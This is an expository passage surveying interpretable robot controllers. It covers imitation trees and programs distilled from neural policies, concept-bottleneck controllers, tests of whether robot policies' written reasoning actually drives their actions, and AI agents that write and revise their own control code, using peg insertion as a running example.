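A network's internal features may have no names because training doesn't require any. Some researchers therefore build controllers that people can read. One way is to train a neural policy as usual and then fit a decision tree or a short program that imitates it. Another is to have the controller describe each scene in named concepts, such as "the door is open", and choose its actions from those descriptions alone. A reader can see whether a peg controller of either type uses the hole or the mark. Both approaches have worked on fairly simple tasks, but contact-rich tasks are harder.

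### Imitating a neural policy

Researchers call the readable imitation a surrogate policy. Fitting one is easier than learning from rewards, because the neural policy provides an answer for every state. The engineer only has to feed it the state and record the action. A common procedure, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has five steps:

1. Run the neural policy and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
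2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. Run the tree as the controller and record the states that it visits.
4. Compute the neural policy's action for each of these states and add the new pairs to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data and go back to step 3, for a set number of rounds.

A slightly inaccurate tree soon reaches states that the neural policy never visits, such as a peg resting on the rim. Without steps 3 and 4, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

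Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate acts like the original. For a surrogate g, a neural policy π and a collection of states D,

fidelity = the share of states s in D for which g(s) = π(s).

For continuous actions, such as joint movements, researchers measure the average distance between g(s) and π(s) instead.

Fidelity depends on the choice of D. Suppose the neural policy follows only the mark, and D contains only plates from the old tool. A tree that brings the peg down at the hole then has a fidelity of 100%, and its readers would wrongly conclude that the policy follows the hole. The remedy is to add edited inputs to D in which the hole and the mark are apart. The tree that follows the hole disagrees with the policy on these inputs, so the fitting algorithm will choose the mark instead, if the mark is among the tree's inputs. If it is not, no tree will fit well, and the evaluator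 can tell from the low fidelity that an input is missing, but not which one.

High fidelity at each step doesn't guarantee similar episodes either. If a surrogate agrees with the policy 99% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, it gets through 200 steps without a single disagreement in only 13% of episodes. Many disagreements are harmless, so some versions of the procedure weight each state by

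w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the neural policy expects from state s, and the second term is the return it expects after the worst possible action. A state in which any action will do gets a weight near zero.

An engineer can use a surrogate to explain the neural policy or to replace it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, object to the first use. If the surrogate matched the network perfectly, the engineer could discard the network. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and when something looks odd it is hard to tell whether the network or the explanation is at fault. In the second use, how closely the surrogate matches the network hardly matters, because the surrogate is the controller and people can read its reasons directly. The engineer then has to check whether it performs well enough.

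### Programs that drive a racing car

Rudin and colleagues trace the practice of approximating opaque models with simpler ones to the mid-1990s. Work on readable programs for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning largely starts with *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, in which Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced the PIRL framework. They tested it mainly on a simulated racing car with 29 sensors, where the policy controls steering and acceleration.

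In PIRL, a person first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general form of the program and leaves blanks. The racing sketch allowed any number of if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller. A PID controller computes its command from the error, the gap between a measured value and its target:

command = c₁ · (current error) + c₂ · (sum of recent errors) + c₃ · (latest change).

The search had to find the program's conditions, sensors and constants. It looked for the program e that minimised Σₕ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖, where e_N is a trained neural policy and each h is a history of sensor readings. After each round, it added histories from the program's own laps, as in steps 3 and 4 above.

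The resulting acceleration program uses two of the 29 sensors. It adjusts the engine speed towards 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and towards 0.40 otherwise. The table compares the steering and acceleration programs with the neural policy they imitate.

| Measure | Neural policy | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
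| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Spread of steering commands, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Distance before a crash, harder track, with the two key sensors failing at random (50%) | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| New tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The programs were 13% slower than the neural policy on one track and 45% slower on the other, but they drove more smoothly and could handle tracks on which the neural policy crashed. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch prevents the search from fitting the quirks of one track. The sketch contains expert knowledge, since control engineers have long known that PID controllers suit problems of this type. Without the sketch, the search ran for twelve hours and found no program that could finish a lap.

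To use the method for insertion, someone would have to write a sketch for freeing a jammed peg. This would take less knowledge than writing a full solution, because the search fills in the forces, angles and timings. An engineer might write "if the sideways force exceeds [blank], tilt by [blank], otherwise push with [blank]". But Jin and colleagues found that the useful recovery movements are hard to list, so a short sketch might leave out the one that works.

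It is also easier to prove how a program will behave, even when nobody knows the best method. Verma and colleagues used standard verification software to prove statements about their programs. For example, if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, two consecutive acceleration commands differ by at most 0.49. Their neural policy, with three layers of 600 nodes and some smaller ones, was too large for the verifiers of the time. A similar proof for an insertion program could establish a limit on the force it commands, but not on the actual contact force, which also depends on the parts and the arm.

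### What imitation trees reveal and miss

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which needs no sketch. It runs DAgger, or its weighted version, for ten rounds of 10,000 steps and converts the best tree into a Python program. Each test compares either one input or the difference between two inputs with a threshold, as in "the player's height minus the ball's height". On Atari games, no tree came close to the neural policy without these difference tests. The inputs are object positions taken from the game's memory, so the program does not have to interpret the screen.

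With 64 nodes, the programs consistently matched or beat the neural policies on six of eight Atari games. On simulated robots, they matched the neural policies on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which have to stay upright.

In an appendix, Kohler and colleagues report which inputs mattered most in trees of 16 nodes. For Hopper, a robot that moves forward by jumping on one leg, the most important input was the height of its torso. But the trees couldn't control Hopper, so the importance score describes a poor imitation of the neural policy, even though torso height seems a sensible input for a robot that must stay upright. The trees probably failed to reproduce what the neural policy does to keep Hopper balanced.

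The results for Seaquest and Kangaroo are more convincing. The Seaquest manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game's reward favours killing enemies. The trees' most important inputs did not include the divers in Seaquest or the joey in Kangaroo. When Kohler and colleagues watched the neural policies and the programs play, both fought sharks in Seaquest and monkeys in Kangaroo, so the trees had correctly shown what the agents pursued. But the researchers could see that an input was missing because they knew the aim of each game. An evaluator of an insertion policy would notice if the hole were missing from the list of important inputs, but might not notice a missing force reading that only a skilled installer relies on.

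The fault was easy to correct because the program could be edited. Kohler and colleagues added a line to the Seaquest program that sends the player up once it has a diver on board. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. In Pong, they removed the program's reliance on the opponent's paddle by replacing the paddle's height with the ball's in one of its six tests.

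Readable code may still be hard to understand. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. Anyone can calculate the result, but it's hard to see why it would matter to a player. The fitting algorithm may have picked this test because the difference happened to separate the recorded actions well.

Another of the paper's examples shows that a program can match a controller perfectly for the wrong reasons. INTERPRETER produced a program to imitate a human rule for fertilising maize, which applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose the same amount as the rule in every state, and an agronomy expert approved the inputs it relied on. Yet each of its five tests subtracts another quantity from a nitrogen reading, and only two involve the date, while the original rule, as the paper describes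 it, depends only on the date. The program matches the rule because nitrogen, biomass and the date change together over a season, so the two could choose different amounts in an unusual year. Because the right explanation was known in advance, the example also works as a proxy task, which the surrogate fails. The expert's approval may have made matters worse, because the program's reasons sound better than the rule's real ones.

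### Decisions through named concepts

A controller with a concept bottleneck first converts its input into a list of named concepts, and its decision can depend only on that list. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a real robot arm with seven joints in four household tasks: storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing iced cola and brewing coffee. Each task takes 7 to 11 decisions. At each one, the controller chooses the next skill, such as "open the fridge" or "move the bread to the plate", from a fixed list.

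A language model proposes the concepts from the task description, the list of skills and the expert's sequence of skills. Each concept is a yes-or-no statement that someone could check in a single image, such as "the bread is inside the microwave". The researchers then remove ambiguous, invisible, irrelevant or redundant concepts, which leaves 11 to 21 per task. GPT-5.1, which accepts images, labels each remaining concept as true or false in recorded scenes. A small network layer learns from these labels to estimate each concept as a value between 0 and 1, and a decision tree learns to choose the skill from the values at the current and previous decisions. The robot needs neither large model when it runs.

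The researchers report a completion rate, the share of the task's decisions a controller gets right before it first departs from the expert's sequence. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Controller | Fruit and snacks | Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model choosing skills directly | 43 | 68 | 20 | 5 |
| Same concepts, weighted sum instead of a tree | 100 | 80 | 87 | 18 |
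| ConceptTree | 95 | 85 | 95 | 37 |
| ConceptTree without the previous decision's concepts | 96 | 36 | 78 | 23 |

In the bread task, when the bread is inside and the microwave door is closed, the robot has to set the switch and then open the door. Setting the switch doesn't change any of the listed concepts, so the tree can't pick the next step unless its input also includes whether the door was open one decision earlier. On the coffee task, ConceptTree completed about four of eleven decisions on average. That result varied by 17 points across training runs and comes from only five episodes per run.

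A completion rate measures agreement with one expert sequence. In the cola task, the expert opens the fridge, takes out a cup of ice, closes the fridge, and much later opens it again to put the milk away. A controller that put the milk away while the fridge was first open would save two steps, but its choice would count as an error. Some of the low scores could reflect reasonable alternatives like this, unless the instructions fixed the order.

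The tree's short paths do help in tracing errors. The average number of tests per decision ranged from 3.2 for fruit and snacks to 5.8 for coffee. In one case, after the robot had put the bread in the microwave, the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it because the concept "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree selected the correct action. In another case, the robot tried to open a cabinet that was already open because "cabinet door open" had a value of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29.

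These thresholds also make the tree harder to interpret, because a user has to know the threshold as well as the name of the concept. Most people would take 0.555 to mean that the bread is probably inside, but the tree counts it as a no. In the cabinet example, the tree would count 0.30 as a yes.

The names themselves may also become less accurate during training. The concept layer minimises the sum of two errors,

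L_concept + λ · L_skill,

where the first measures disagreement with the labels, and the second measures how badly the concept values predict the expert's next skill. A larger λ encourages the values to carry whatever information helps to choose the skill, even if it has little to do with their names. On recorded coffee scenes, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44% to 80%, with trees of depth 10. On the cola task, larger weights reduced it. Wen and colleagues suggest that a strong second term can distort the concepts. Their comparison measured the choice of skill, so we don't know whether a value labelled "pot empty" still tracked whether the pot was empty when the coffee score was highest.

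ConceptTree requires a reference solution. The expert's sequence informs the choice of concepts, supplies the training labels for the skills and determines the score. The method also needs this sequence to find which concept to correct, because it compares the path the tree took with the nearest path ending in the expert's skill. The tree doesn't explain how the robot handles contact. It explains why the robot opens the microwave next, but a neural network trained with human demonstrations and corrections controls how the robot pulls the handle.

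Still, choosing concepts needs less expertise than solving the task. An installer who can't explain how to free a jammed window might be able to say "the lower corner is caught" or "it is sliding again". A robot could learn by trial and error what to do in each of these states, with no expert sequence to copy. If its controller did as well as an unrestricted neural policy, the concepts would be enough for the task. If it did worse, either a concept would be missing or the training would have failed. Detecting such concepts would require force readings and some memory of recent contact, which ConceptTree's single images don't provide.

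### What grows as tasks get harder

Harder tasks make readable controllers longer, less accurate or both. Having more outputs can by itself make them much longer. A decision tree of depth 10 applies up to ten tests in a row, so it can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. For an arm with seven joints, each leaf needs seven numbers, so the full tree has 7,168 output values in addition to 1,023 tests. At five seconds per value, reading the outputs would take about ten hours. If the policy outputs 50 actions at a time, as π0.5 does, the tree has 358,400 output values.

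Even such a tree may be too coarse for insertion, because each leaf gives a single fixed action. Suppose the hole can be anywhere in a 10 cm square, with 2 mm of clearance on each side. One fixed target works for holes within 2 mm of it in each direction, so each leaf covers a 4 mm square. The tree then needs 25 × 25 = 625 leaves just to reach the hole. If the plate can also turn and the tree must distinguish ten angles, it needs 6,250 leaves and a depth of 13. The rule "go to the hole" describes the same behaviour in one line. PIRL avoids the problem by putting a formula in each branch, but someone has to know which type of formula fits.

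More inputs cause a similar problem. INTERPRETER tests differences between pairs of inputs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The lever policy of Remman and colleagues had eight inputs and so 28 pairs. Seaquest has 172 inputs and 14,706 pairs, which exceeded the computer's memory, so Kohler and colleagues removed the inputs that never change, leaving 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values and over 19 billion pairs, and a single pixel means little to a reader. A readable controller that works from images therefore needs a separate network to identify the objects, as in ConceptTree, and that network can make mistakes.

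Longer tasks give a controller more chances to make an error. If errors are independent, a controller that gets each decision right 90% of the time completes a task of eleven decisions without error in 31% of attempts. Longer tasks also give the reader more to check. At 50 decisions a second and ten tests per decision, a reader must check 5,000 tests to follow a ten-second insertion.

Contact adds different regimes of behaviour, and each may need its own rule. If each of four possible contact points can be apart, sticking or sliding, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, though geometry rules many of them out. Hidden quantities such as friction complicate the rules further, because the rules then need past sensor readings. Half a second of force data at 100 readings a second adds 50 inputs for each direction of force.

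A surrogate can misrepresent a correct neural policy when a task has several good strategies. Suppose a policy frees a stuck peg by tilting it 3 degrees left or right at random. A tree that minimises the average squared error will predict the mean, which is no tilt, an action that the neural policy never takes and that leaves the peg stuck. Fitting each strategy separately would solve this, but someone must first notice that there are two.

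### Measuring readability without readers

Testing how well people understand many policies is expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) looks for a substitute that a computer can measure. It focuses on simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out from a policy's description what it will do in a given state. The paper uses the time a computer takes to work out a single action as a proxy for the effort a person would need to do the same, and the size of the policy's code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

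To make the comparison fair, the researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python with each multiplication and comparison written out, which they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same value even when one had many more parameters than another, which contradicts earlier studies with human readers.

They used imitation to produce about 40,000 policies from four families: linear formulas, decision trees, trees that also test differences between inputs, and small neural networks. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots that walk, hop or swim, and four Atari games. On the control problems and the robots, DAgger produced better policies than copying recorded actions.

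No policy family was best overall. Trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when readability was measured by code size. Neural networks tended to perform better on the control problems, and trees on the Atari games. Whether readability was measured by time per action or code size, the best compromise between readability and reward was a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. More readable policies did not always get less reward, and the least readable ones failed to solve Pong.

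Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, with 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, with 17, but none solved Seaquest, with 180. INTERPRETER's trees had roughly matched a different neural policy on Seaquest, so this failure depends partly on the choice of neural policy and on the score that counts as solving the game. In a model trained to predict readability from a task's properties, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the importance when readability was measured by computing time and 36% when it was measured by code size. Part of this effect comes from the measure itself, because an unfolded linear policy multiplies every input by a weight for every action.

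The two proxies, computing time and size, disagree most about large trees. The tree of depth 10 needs only ten tests per action but has 7,168 output values, so it looks readable judged by computing time and unreadable judged by size. Either proxy may be right, depending on the reader. An operator who wants to know why the arm just moved needs to read only one path, while an evaluator looking for shortcuts has to read the whole tree.

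Neither proxy depends on what the inputs mean. If someone replaced every input name in a program with a meaningless code of the same length, the program's run time and size would stay the same, but nobody could judge its reasons. The Seaquest test that compares a shark's height with a submarine's horizontal position takes no longer to compute than a useful test. Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with the conclusions of earlier user studies, most of which concerned prediction models. They did not test whether people could predict these policies' actions.

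### Which tasks researchers have explained

The tasks in this literature are much simpler than insertion. INTERPRETER's appendix compares eight methods for explaining controllers, including INTERPRETER itself, by the problems their developers tested them on. Three were tested on what it classes as toy problems, three on Atari games, and two on a mixture of control problems, games and simulated robots. The 2025 evaluation has no manipulation task. The review by Rudin and colleagues illustrates readable policies with the tasks of balancing a pole on a cart and stacking blocks, and describes the state of the blocks in statements such as "block 1 is on the table".

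These tasks suit the methods because their inputs already have names. Wen and colleagues similarly note that readable policies typically rely on few or structured inputs instead of images. In these comparisons, the simulated robots are the closest match to contact-rich manipulation because their feet strike the ground and may slip. They are also among the harder cases for trees and programs, which failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

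The literature doesn't show that explanations get worse smoothly as tasks get harder, because few studies vary the difficulty of one task and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could do this with an insertion task, starting with a wide hole, a fixed plate and exact positions. One change at a time, they could reduce the clearance, let the plate turn, hide the friction and replace the positions with images. At each stage they could record how large a surrogate must be to match the neural policy's success, and whether it still identifies a mark they planted. The simplest version would have a known solution, so researchers could tell from the first errors which kind of difficulty affects the method.

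### Whether readability costs performance

Rudin and colleagues argue that engineers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. They reject the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform almost equally well on a problem. If the set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. They suggest a rule of thumb that if several very different learning algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. D'Amour and colleagues showed that having many equally good models makes a policy's reasons uncertain, but it also improves the chance of finding a model whose reasons people can read.

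Rudin and colleagues apply the argument to a robotic surgeon. People often pose a choice between an accurate but opaque robot and a less accurate human. Rudin and colleagues reply that a readable robot would remove the need to choose, and they see no reason to expect it to be worse. Their evidence comes mainly from tables of data and image classification, neither of which resembles the long series of movements in contact with soft tissue that surgery also requires. They also acknowledge that in 2021 they knew of no general, well-performing readable method for deep reinforcement learning. For images, they accept a weaker form of readability, such as a network showing which parts of an image resemble which training examples. People might still not know why an insertion policy that met this standard tilts the peg.

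Results since then support part of their case. PIRL's programs drove on new tracks where the neural policy crashed, and INTERPRETER's trees matched neural policies on most of the Atari games. The 45% slower laps and the failures on Hopper and Walker2d are evidence against it, as is the coffee task, where the completion rate rose as training put less emphasis on what the concepts mean.

A good readable controller may exist even when imitation fails to find one. INTERPRETER uses CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm that chooses each test in turn and never revisits it. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69% accuracy on new data, while a method that searches for the best overall tree found one with 9 leaves and 73% accuracy. Such a search could in principle find smaller controllers. But at the time of their review, these methods could handle only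 thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no inputs in a reasonable time, far fewer than a robot's sensors provide. Imitation also restricts the search to programs that behave like one particular network, although a simpler strategy might work just as well.

Readable rules also make experiments easier on tasks without a reference solution. Suppose an insertion program contains the rule "if the sideways force has exceeded 4 newtons for 0.2 seconds, tilt the peg by 2 degrees". Even if no expert can say whether 4 newtons is right, an engineer can change it to 8, or delete the rule, and count how many pegs still go in. To run the same experiment on a neural policy, the engineer would first have to find the features that represent the threshold and a way to change them without affecting anything else.

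## Robots that state their reasons in words

An engineer can read a rule in a program and change it. Some researchers want something similar from neural policies, so they train a policy to describe the scene and state its plan in words before each action. They call this text an embodied chain of thought, after the intermediate steps that language models write when solving hard problems.

The reasons a robot policy states in words are another output of its network, and like a heatmap, they can be wrong about what produced the action. If they were accurate, an evaluator could judge them without knowing the best way to do the task. For example, "the mark is at 10 cm, so lower the peg there" would show that the policy follows the mark.

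### Where the explanations come from

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write out its reasoning before each action. The policy restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names a movement such as "move left", and gives image coordinates for the gripper and the objects in view. In tests on a real arm with new objects, spatial relations and instructions, it succeeded 28 percentage points more often than a standard OpenVLA policy trained on the same demonstrations.

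The people who recorded the demonstrations had not explained their movements, so other models supplied the explanations afterwards. A vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector located the objects. A program converted the arm's motion over the next four time steps into one of 729 set phrases. Google's language model Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, the scene description and the phrases for movements the arm had already made, and wrote the plan, the current step and a short explanation of each movement.

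Suppose a demonstrator lowers a peg onto plates from the old tool, where the mark is always level with the hole. Gemini would probably write that the peg has to be above the hole. A policy can learn to repeat that sentence perfectly and still aim at the mark, because the sentence fits the movement on every training plate. The policy's text would then give Gemini's guess about the demonstrator's reason.

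The text can still raise the success rate. A network that has to output the positions of objects learns to locate them, and its actions may draw on the same internal features even if they ignore the finished text. The action may also depend on the text itself, but only in that case is the text a cause. The policy's structure permits both. It first draws a text z given the observation o, and then an action a given both:

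π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

Because o also appears in the last factor, the image can determine the action directly.

Zawalski and colleagues also report that people could correct the robot's behaviour by editing mistakes in its written reasoning. If an edit changes the robot's movement, the text has some influence at that point. The unedited text may have had less influence, since it usually agrees with what the image already suggests.

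### Cutting the text short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measure this influence with a score they call action faithfulness. They stop the policy after the first i of its N pieces of text and make it act at once. The score is the distance between that action Aᵢ and the action A that follows the full text:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The table shows an invented example in which an action is a movement of the gripper in centimetres (right, forward, up).

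| Text before the action | Action | Distance from the final action |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.8, 0.1, −1.0) | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Task and plan | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Task, plan and movement | (2.5, 0, −1.0) | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Full text | (3.0, 0, −1.0) | 0 |

The distance of 2.5 shows that the text after the plan changes the action considerably, but not that the action follows what the text describes. A policy could write "move left" and go further right. The change may not even depend on the content of the text. The policy was not trained on half-finished text, and the unfamiliar input alone could disturb the action. That explanation is likelier in this example, because the policy acts almost normally when it writes nothing.

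Duan and colleagues report notably low scores for real policies that write nothing before acting. They suggest that this is because the policies were built from OpenVLA, which learned to act without text. Whatever the cause, the image and the instruction evidently determine much of the action before the text begins. A policy might still rely on the text when the image is ambiguous, so a low score does not prove that the text is useless.

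Replacing part of the text would be a better test than cutting it, because the altered text keeps a familiar form and the test shows the direction of the effect as well as its size. An evaluator could change "hole at 10 cm" to "hole at 13 cm", leave the image alone, and record where the peg comes down. If the landing point moves 1 cm toward 13 cm, the text determines a third of the aim.

Duan and colleagues mainly aimed to speed up the original method, which took about 5 seconds per action in their simulated LIBERO tests. Because the plan changes little between steps, they let the policy reuse earlier text. In their fastest version, the robot acts while the policy generates new text in the background. That version took 0.7 seconds per action and succeeded in 77.5% of trials, compared with 70.3% for the original, but its actions generally depended less on the text, as measured by action faithfulness.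 Even 0.7 seconds is long for contact tasks, because a peg can jam in less time, and the text would then describe the scene before the jam.

### Comparing the plan with the outcome

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean the match between a written plan and the physical result of the actions that follow. They trained π0 to write plans such as "pick up the soup" between stretches of movement. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan named the soup but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

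In their remedy, SEAL, the policy proposes ten different action sequences for the current plan, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, which accepts images, then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot executes the first sequence that matches. SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, its success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

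The gap between a robot's stated plan and the outcome is a poor measure of whether the plan guided its actions. The gap will be large if a policy follows its plan but grips clumsily, and there will be none if a policy succeeds without using its plan. SEAL also selects actions to fit the plan, so a close match is no evidence that the plan produced the actions.

The comparison is more useful as a check on outcomes. The policy's own plan splits the task into steps, and a verifier can test each one without an expert's solution. For insertion, though, SEAL would need a simulator that predicts contact well. Wu and colleagues also warn that their verifier can misjudge fine interactions between gripper and object.

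### Editing the scene to test the explanation

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from functionality, which the earlier work tends to mix. Text is functional if it improves performance. The paper studies driving policies that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before outputting a path.

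Under a strict definition of faithfulness, a driving policy's path may depend on the scene only through the text it writes. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the image suggests. Training for this directly is impractical, so the policy is trained for consistency instead. A judge checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification directly to path. A faithful policy must pass all five checks, but a policy can pass them and still compute its path by some means other than the text.

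An annotator compared 200 pairs of explanations from Alpamayo, a driving model, before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the explanations had stayed the same or got worse. A separate driving policy was then trained with Pinocchio, a model that scores the five links. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this policy's explanations passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% higher. A policy rewarded for matching an expert's explanations reached 57.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the labels that trained Pinocchio and the final verdicts, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges consistency.

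In the most direct test, Gemini painted a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into images of 66 scenes. The researchers measured the percentage of scenes in which the text and the path were each appropriate to the hazard. The last column gives the percentage in which both were appropriate and the text correctly connected the hazard to the manoeuvre.

| Policy | Text responds | Path responds | Both, correctly connected |
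|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Rewarded for matching expert explanations | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded for accurate paths only | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the policy in the first row as 1.6 times better than Alpamayo, but the comparison is five scenes against three, too few to establish a difference. The Pinocchio policy's path responded in 21 scenes, and in 16 of them the text did not correctly explain the response. If text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about 5.8% of scenes, not far below the observed 7.6%. The researchers note that none of the models had trained on generated images, so the low scores partly reflect unfamiliar input.

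These results apply only indirectly to manipulation. The test compared predicted paths without driving the cars, and a few words such as "yield" cover most driving decisions. No similar vocabulary exists for freeing a jammed peg, and editing an image cannot change the force on a robot's wrist. But the method still works when the stated reason is visible. If a policy writes that it is tilting the peg because the peg touches the rim, an evaluator can edit the image so that the peg no longer touches the rim, then check whether the policy stops both giving that reason and tilting the peg.

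### Agents that write their own control programs

In 2026 several groups gave a general-purpose AI model direct control of a robot. The model receives camera images and can command motion. It writes code, runs it, looks at the result and revises the code until it judges the task complete. The text and code it produces are much more detailed than an embodied chain of thought.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents Apple's version, AMP1, which supplies no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. With Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 85.6% of episodes on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark on which the best VLA reached 49.2%. With Claude Opus 5.5 on a real arm, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, against 49 for FLUX 3 Action, a learned policy, and 30 for π0.5. AMP1 could restart the arm after a controller error, while such errors ended the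 other policies' attempts. Without restarts, it succeeded in 94 trials. It was slow, averaging 280 seconds per success, 211 of which the model spent reasoning.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, chose tasks closer to assembly. Their system, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations. It joined eight parts into four pairs in 8 of 10 trials, turned six dice to a requested number in all 10 trials, and folded a towel with both arms moving together in 3 of 5.

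They also compared the agent with ASPIRE, a system that writes a program, refines it in simulation and on the robot, and then freezes it. Both used the same model.

| Task | Frozen program, simulation | Frozen program, real robot | Agent revising its code, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assembling four pairs | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Building a block pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

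Jia and colleagues adapted ASPIRE to their robot, and its developers might have got better results with it. The gap still matters for anyone who hopes to read the controller, because the frozen program is completely readable but mostly fails, while the controller that works also includes a neural network that decides when and how to rewrite the programs.

### What a program reveals about reasons

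A program is better evidence of the robot's reasons than a VLA's text in one important respect, because the robot executes the program. If the code computes a target position from a depth image and sends it to the arm, that computation causes the movement. A reader can trace which measurements the code used, and an evaluator can rerun it on altered data. Unlike a program distilled from a neural policy, it does not approximate another controller.

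In one task from the benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot has to line up five nesting dolls from largest to smallest. Suppose an agent's program closes the gripper on each doll, records the width at which the fingers stop, and sorts the five widths. A reader of the program can see that the dolls' paint and distance from the camera don't affect the order. The reader can also see how the program could fail, because a nesting doll's head is narrower than its belly. If the fingers stop at 34 mm on the largest doll's head and at 40 mm on the next doll's belly, the program will swap them. If a VLA instead writes "the largest doll is on the left", the reader has no measurement to check and can't tell where to look for a mistake.

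Similarly, a real robot running AMP1 weighed corner brackets on a balance scale when told to sort them by weight.

Some of the reasons in such programs concern the robot's sensors. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent working with an air fryer recorded that its wrist camera's depth readings were unreliable closer than about 30 cm, so its code used distances from an external camera instead. An engineer can check that claim without being an expert in the task, by holding an object at a known distance and comparing the readings.

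However, the names in a program are no more trustworthy than sentences. A variable called `hole_centre` may hold the centre of the darkest patch in the image, which could be the ink mark rather than the hole. The evaluator has to examine how the code computes the value, but cannot follow the computation past a call to another neural network that finds an object.

Many decisions also do not appear in the code. Bagherieh and colleagues searched 1,200 simulated episodes for recurring skills. Some appeared only in the model's written reasoning, including grasping an object by its handle or stem (34% of episodes), ordering and stacking (12%) and ruling out a failed strategy (12%). An evaluator can judge these only from the model's own account. In one real trial, the model wrote that "the block is probably hidden under the inverted green mug". The robot moved the mug and found the block behind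 it. The statement was wrong, but moving the mug would have been the right action whether the block was believed to be under it or behind it, so the success does not show which belief the model acted on.

Words may also leave out much of what the model uses. When the researchers replaced AMP1's camera images with textual descriptions, its success rate with Opus 5.5 fell from 82.8% to 36.8%. Such descriptions evidently omit information that the model gets from the images, so a written account of a scene is unlikely to contain all of the model's reasons.

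Written notes allow a stronger test, because someone can delete them or give them to another model. In a second version of AMP1, the agent practises a task and keeps notes and code for later attempts. This raised the success rate on the RoboDojo tasks from 26.4% to 84.1%. The rate fell to 64.0% when the agent kept only the code and to 71.2% when it kept only the notes. Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, scored 19.8% with notes and code from its own practice and 42.7% with those written by Opus 5.5. The notes therefore influence behaviour and contain task information that another model can use.

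The agent's written notes may also contain shortcuts. In a task based on the tile game Mahjong, the robot has to pick up a face-down tile and stand it upright. After comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, the agent recorded which end of the tile was the top. With this rule and another about when to open the gripper, success on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%. The first rule presumably works only if the simulator always lays the tiles the same way round, the same kind of regularity as a mark that is always level with the hole. Because the rule is written down, a reader can question it and an evaluator can test it by turning the tile around.

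### When the agent hands over to a learned policy

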